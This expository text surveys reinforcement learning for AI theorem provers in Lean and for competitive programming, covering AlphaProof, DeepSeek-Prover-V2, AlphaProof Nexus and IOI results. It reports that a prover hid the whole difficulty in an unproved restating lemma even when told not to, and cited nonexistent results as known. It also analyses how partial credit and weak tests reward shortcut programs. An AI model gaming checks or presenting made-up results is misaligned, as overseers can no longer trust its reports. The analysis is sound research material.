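According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the team obtained enough problems by having a version of Gemini translate about a million into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the resulting statements. Allowing disproofs helps because a bad translation often produces a false statement, and disproving it still counts as a success. The methods appeared in *Nature* in November 2025.

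For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variants of each problem and learned from the ones it could prove until it could prove the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that this phase replaced a general training set of 80 million problems with only the target problem and its variants. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A companion system solved a geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points, one short of gold. People had translated the problems by hand, and some solutions took three days.

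*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) split hard theorems into smaller ones. The general model DeepSeek-V3 outlined a proof as a series of lemmas, with the placeholder `sorry` for each missing proof. A smaller model then tried to prove the lemmas one at a time, with the earlier ones available as assumptions. Once it had proved them all, the lemma proofs together formed a complete proof of the original theorem.

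If someone splits the forty-step problem into four lemmas of ten steps, each attempt at a lemma succeeds 10.7% of the time, so proving all four takes about 37 attempts on average, each a quarter as long as a full attempt. Proving the whole theorem at once takes about 7,500 full attempts. Lean makes the split possible because once it has verified a lemma, the rest of the proof can safely rely on it. The outline still has to be right, and Lean can't confirm that the lemmas are provable until they have been proved.

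Ren and colleagues used a few hundred proofs assembled this way, together with the reasoning behind the outlines, to prepare a 671-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning. They then trained it with GRPO, only on problems it could already solve some of the time, with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and 0 otherwise. Early in training, they also penalized proofs that left out the planned lemmas. This penalty improved accuracy on theorems with many steps.

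The model solved 82.4% of miniF2F's test problems within 32 attempts and 88.9% within 8,192, so 256 times as many attempts added only 6.5 points. On PutnamBench, a collection of formalized Putnam problems, it solved 49 of 658.

### Formal provers in 2026

By September 2026, several systems had reported solving all 672 problems in the current version of PutnamBench, according to a note in *Numina Fuse* (2026). *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), by the start-up Axiom, reports that AxiomProver solved all twelve problems of the December 2025 Putnam in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. Axiom's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists the proofs, one of which has 1,701 tactics across 78 theorems. A prover that got each tactic right 99% of the time and had to write that proof in one go would succeed about once in 27 million attempts. It would succeed 80% of the time on a theorem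 of average length for that proof, which is about 22 tactics.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus applies formal proving to open problems. In the most capable version, a Gemini model edits an unfinished Lean proof, reads the compiler's errors and revises. It can also send a single goal to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. A disproof shows that a legal move has led to a dead end, which is the information missing in the `left` example.

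The system solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalog of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. AI systems proved more important results later in 2026, including the matrix-multiplication theorem, but Tsoukalas and colleagues describe in unusual detail how their system failed.

Lean can't rank unfinished proofs, so AlphaProof Nexus uses language models to compare them and directs its search towards the highest-rated ones. On the problems it failed to solve, the top-rated attempts often put the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Such an attempt may have proved every other lemma and still have made no progress. The model kept doing this even when told not to. Other attempts relied on nonexistent results that the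 model presented as known. These errors wasted computation but couldn't lead to a false proof being accepted, because Lean checked the final proofs.

Lean can only check the statement someone gives it. In two of the Erdős problems, the informal wording left the meaning of "density" open, and the system first proved versions that used an unintended meaning. It solved both problems after mathematicians corrected the statements. For the integer sequences, the system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the right opening terms, which is a simple way to guard against many mistranslations.

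Specialized training now seems less necessary than it did in 2024. A basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini alternated with the Lean compiler, also solved all nine Erdős problems, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a system that solved all twelve Putnam problems of 2025 without any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of its own. Both results show that a capable model can use Lean's step-by-step feedback by reading it during an attempt, without anyone converting it into a reward. Reinforcement learning may still be necessary, since both systems use general models that had already been through extensive training.

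### Partial credit for programs

A competitive programming problem describes a task and sets a time limit, and hidden tests check the program's output. The tests can't run until the program is written, and they don't check the reasoning that led to it. A trainer can reward only programs that pass every test, or give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

Partial credit provides a signal when no program passes every test, but it can favor the wrong algorithm. Suppose the task is to count the pairs of numbers in a list that add up to a given total, for lists of up to 200,000 numbers. A brute-force program that checks every pair is easy to write and works on short lists, but the longest lists have 20 billion pairs, too many to check within a two-second limit. An efficient program goes through the list once and keeps a table of the numbers it has seen. If seven of the ten tests use short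 lists, the brute-force program still passes those seven.

| Program | Tests passed | Partial credit | Pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Efficient, with a bug | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Efficient and correct | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 |

If a group contains five brute-force programs and three buggy efficient ones, the average partial credit is 0.51. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the brute-force programs get an advantage of +0.19 and the efficient ones get −0.31. The policy therefore moves away from the only approach that can solve the problem, whereas a pass/fail reward would have given it no signal.

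Partial credit favors brute force on average, not just in one unlucky group. If the policy gets the efficient program right 10% of the time, its efficient attempts average 0.28 with partial credit, compared with 0.7 for brute force. The efficient approach scores higher on average only once the policy gets it right more than 62.5% of the time. With a pass/fail reward, the efficient approach averages 0.1 and brute force averages 0, so training favors the efficient approach as soon as any attempt succeeds.

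One fix is to make partial credit small, for instance by dividing it by ten for any program that doesn't pass every test, and to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the smaller partial credit, the efficient approach needs a success rate of only about 5% to earn a higher average reward than brute force. If the trainer keeps GRPO's division, it cancels the reduction in groups without a full success. Brute force gets an advantage of +0.77 and the buggy efficient programs −1.29 whether the scores are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.07 and 0.02.

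Partial credit works better when a program that passes more tests contains more of the correct solution. It got training started on Sun and colleagues' robot-factory puzzles, for example. In programming contests, many of the easier tests are there to give slow solutions some credit. This is fair to contestants who run out of time, but it makes the contest score a poor training reward for learning efficient algorithms.

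Failed tests can also return error messages, which SDPO uses as token-level feedback, although its gains didn't carry over to new problems.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

Tests check a program on only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass them all. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has an 82% chance of passing 20 random tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. Random tests may also never include an input that exposes the bug, such as a list in which all the numbers are equal.

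Suppose that 4 in 100 attempts at a hard problem are correct, and another 20 pass the tests with a shortcut that fails only on rare inputs. Five out of six rewarded programs are then wrong, and training makes the shortcut more common. The reward rises as it would if the policy were improving, so the trainer needs a separate, stricter set of tests to notice the problem.

Adding more random tests is an inefficient way to catch rare bugs. Test writers do better to target likely mistakes with extreme values, repeated numbers and inputs large enough to expose slow algorithms. A trainer can also use a brute-force program, which is too slow to be a solution but reliable on small inputs, to check a fast program's output on thousands of generated cases.

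### Results in programming contests

OpenAI entered a reasoning model, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, under the same conditions as the human contestants. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the model placed in the 49th percentile and reached a gold-medal score only when OpenAI relaxed the contest's limits. A later model, o3, reached gold within the original limits and without the contest-specific strategies OpenAI had hand-designed for o1-ioi. OpenAI credits the progress to more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering.

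By October 2025, an openly available model could do the same. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b write many programs per problem. They grouped programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted programs from them in turn, which earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 IOI. The grouping is necessary because the contest limits submissions, so the system must choose among its programs largely without the official tests. Agreement between programs is useful evidence that they are correct, but programs from the same model can share a mistake.

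### What limits training in each domain

In mathematics, the main difficulty is that flawed reasoning can be rewarded. Capable models solve enough competition problems to be rewarded regularly, and R1-Zero's results suggest that the noise from giving each solution a single score can average out. But an answer key can't distinguish a proof from a pattern that happens to hold, and a trained verifier can do so only as long as it can still catch the policy's mistakes.

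In formal proof, the main problem is that too few attempts succeed and earn a reward. A proof that Lean verifies is almost always correct, and Lean can locate the first illegal move with little extra computation. Yet rewarding individual tactics added only about three solved problems in Kim and Yun's main comparison. AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on changes that made successes more frequent. Credit assignment remains imprecise because Lean doesn't identify legal moves that lead to a dead end, but search and lemmas reduce this problem by keeping each stretch of reasoning short.

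In competitive programming, a pass/fail reward with thorough tests gives almost no signal on hard problems. Partial credit and weak tests make rewards more frequent but also more often wrong. Wrong rewards are the greater risk in practice, because a trainer will notice a run that gets no reward, while a run that is learning slow or subtly incorrect programs appears to be improving.
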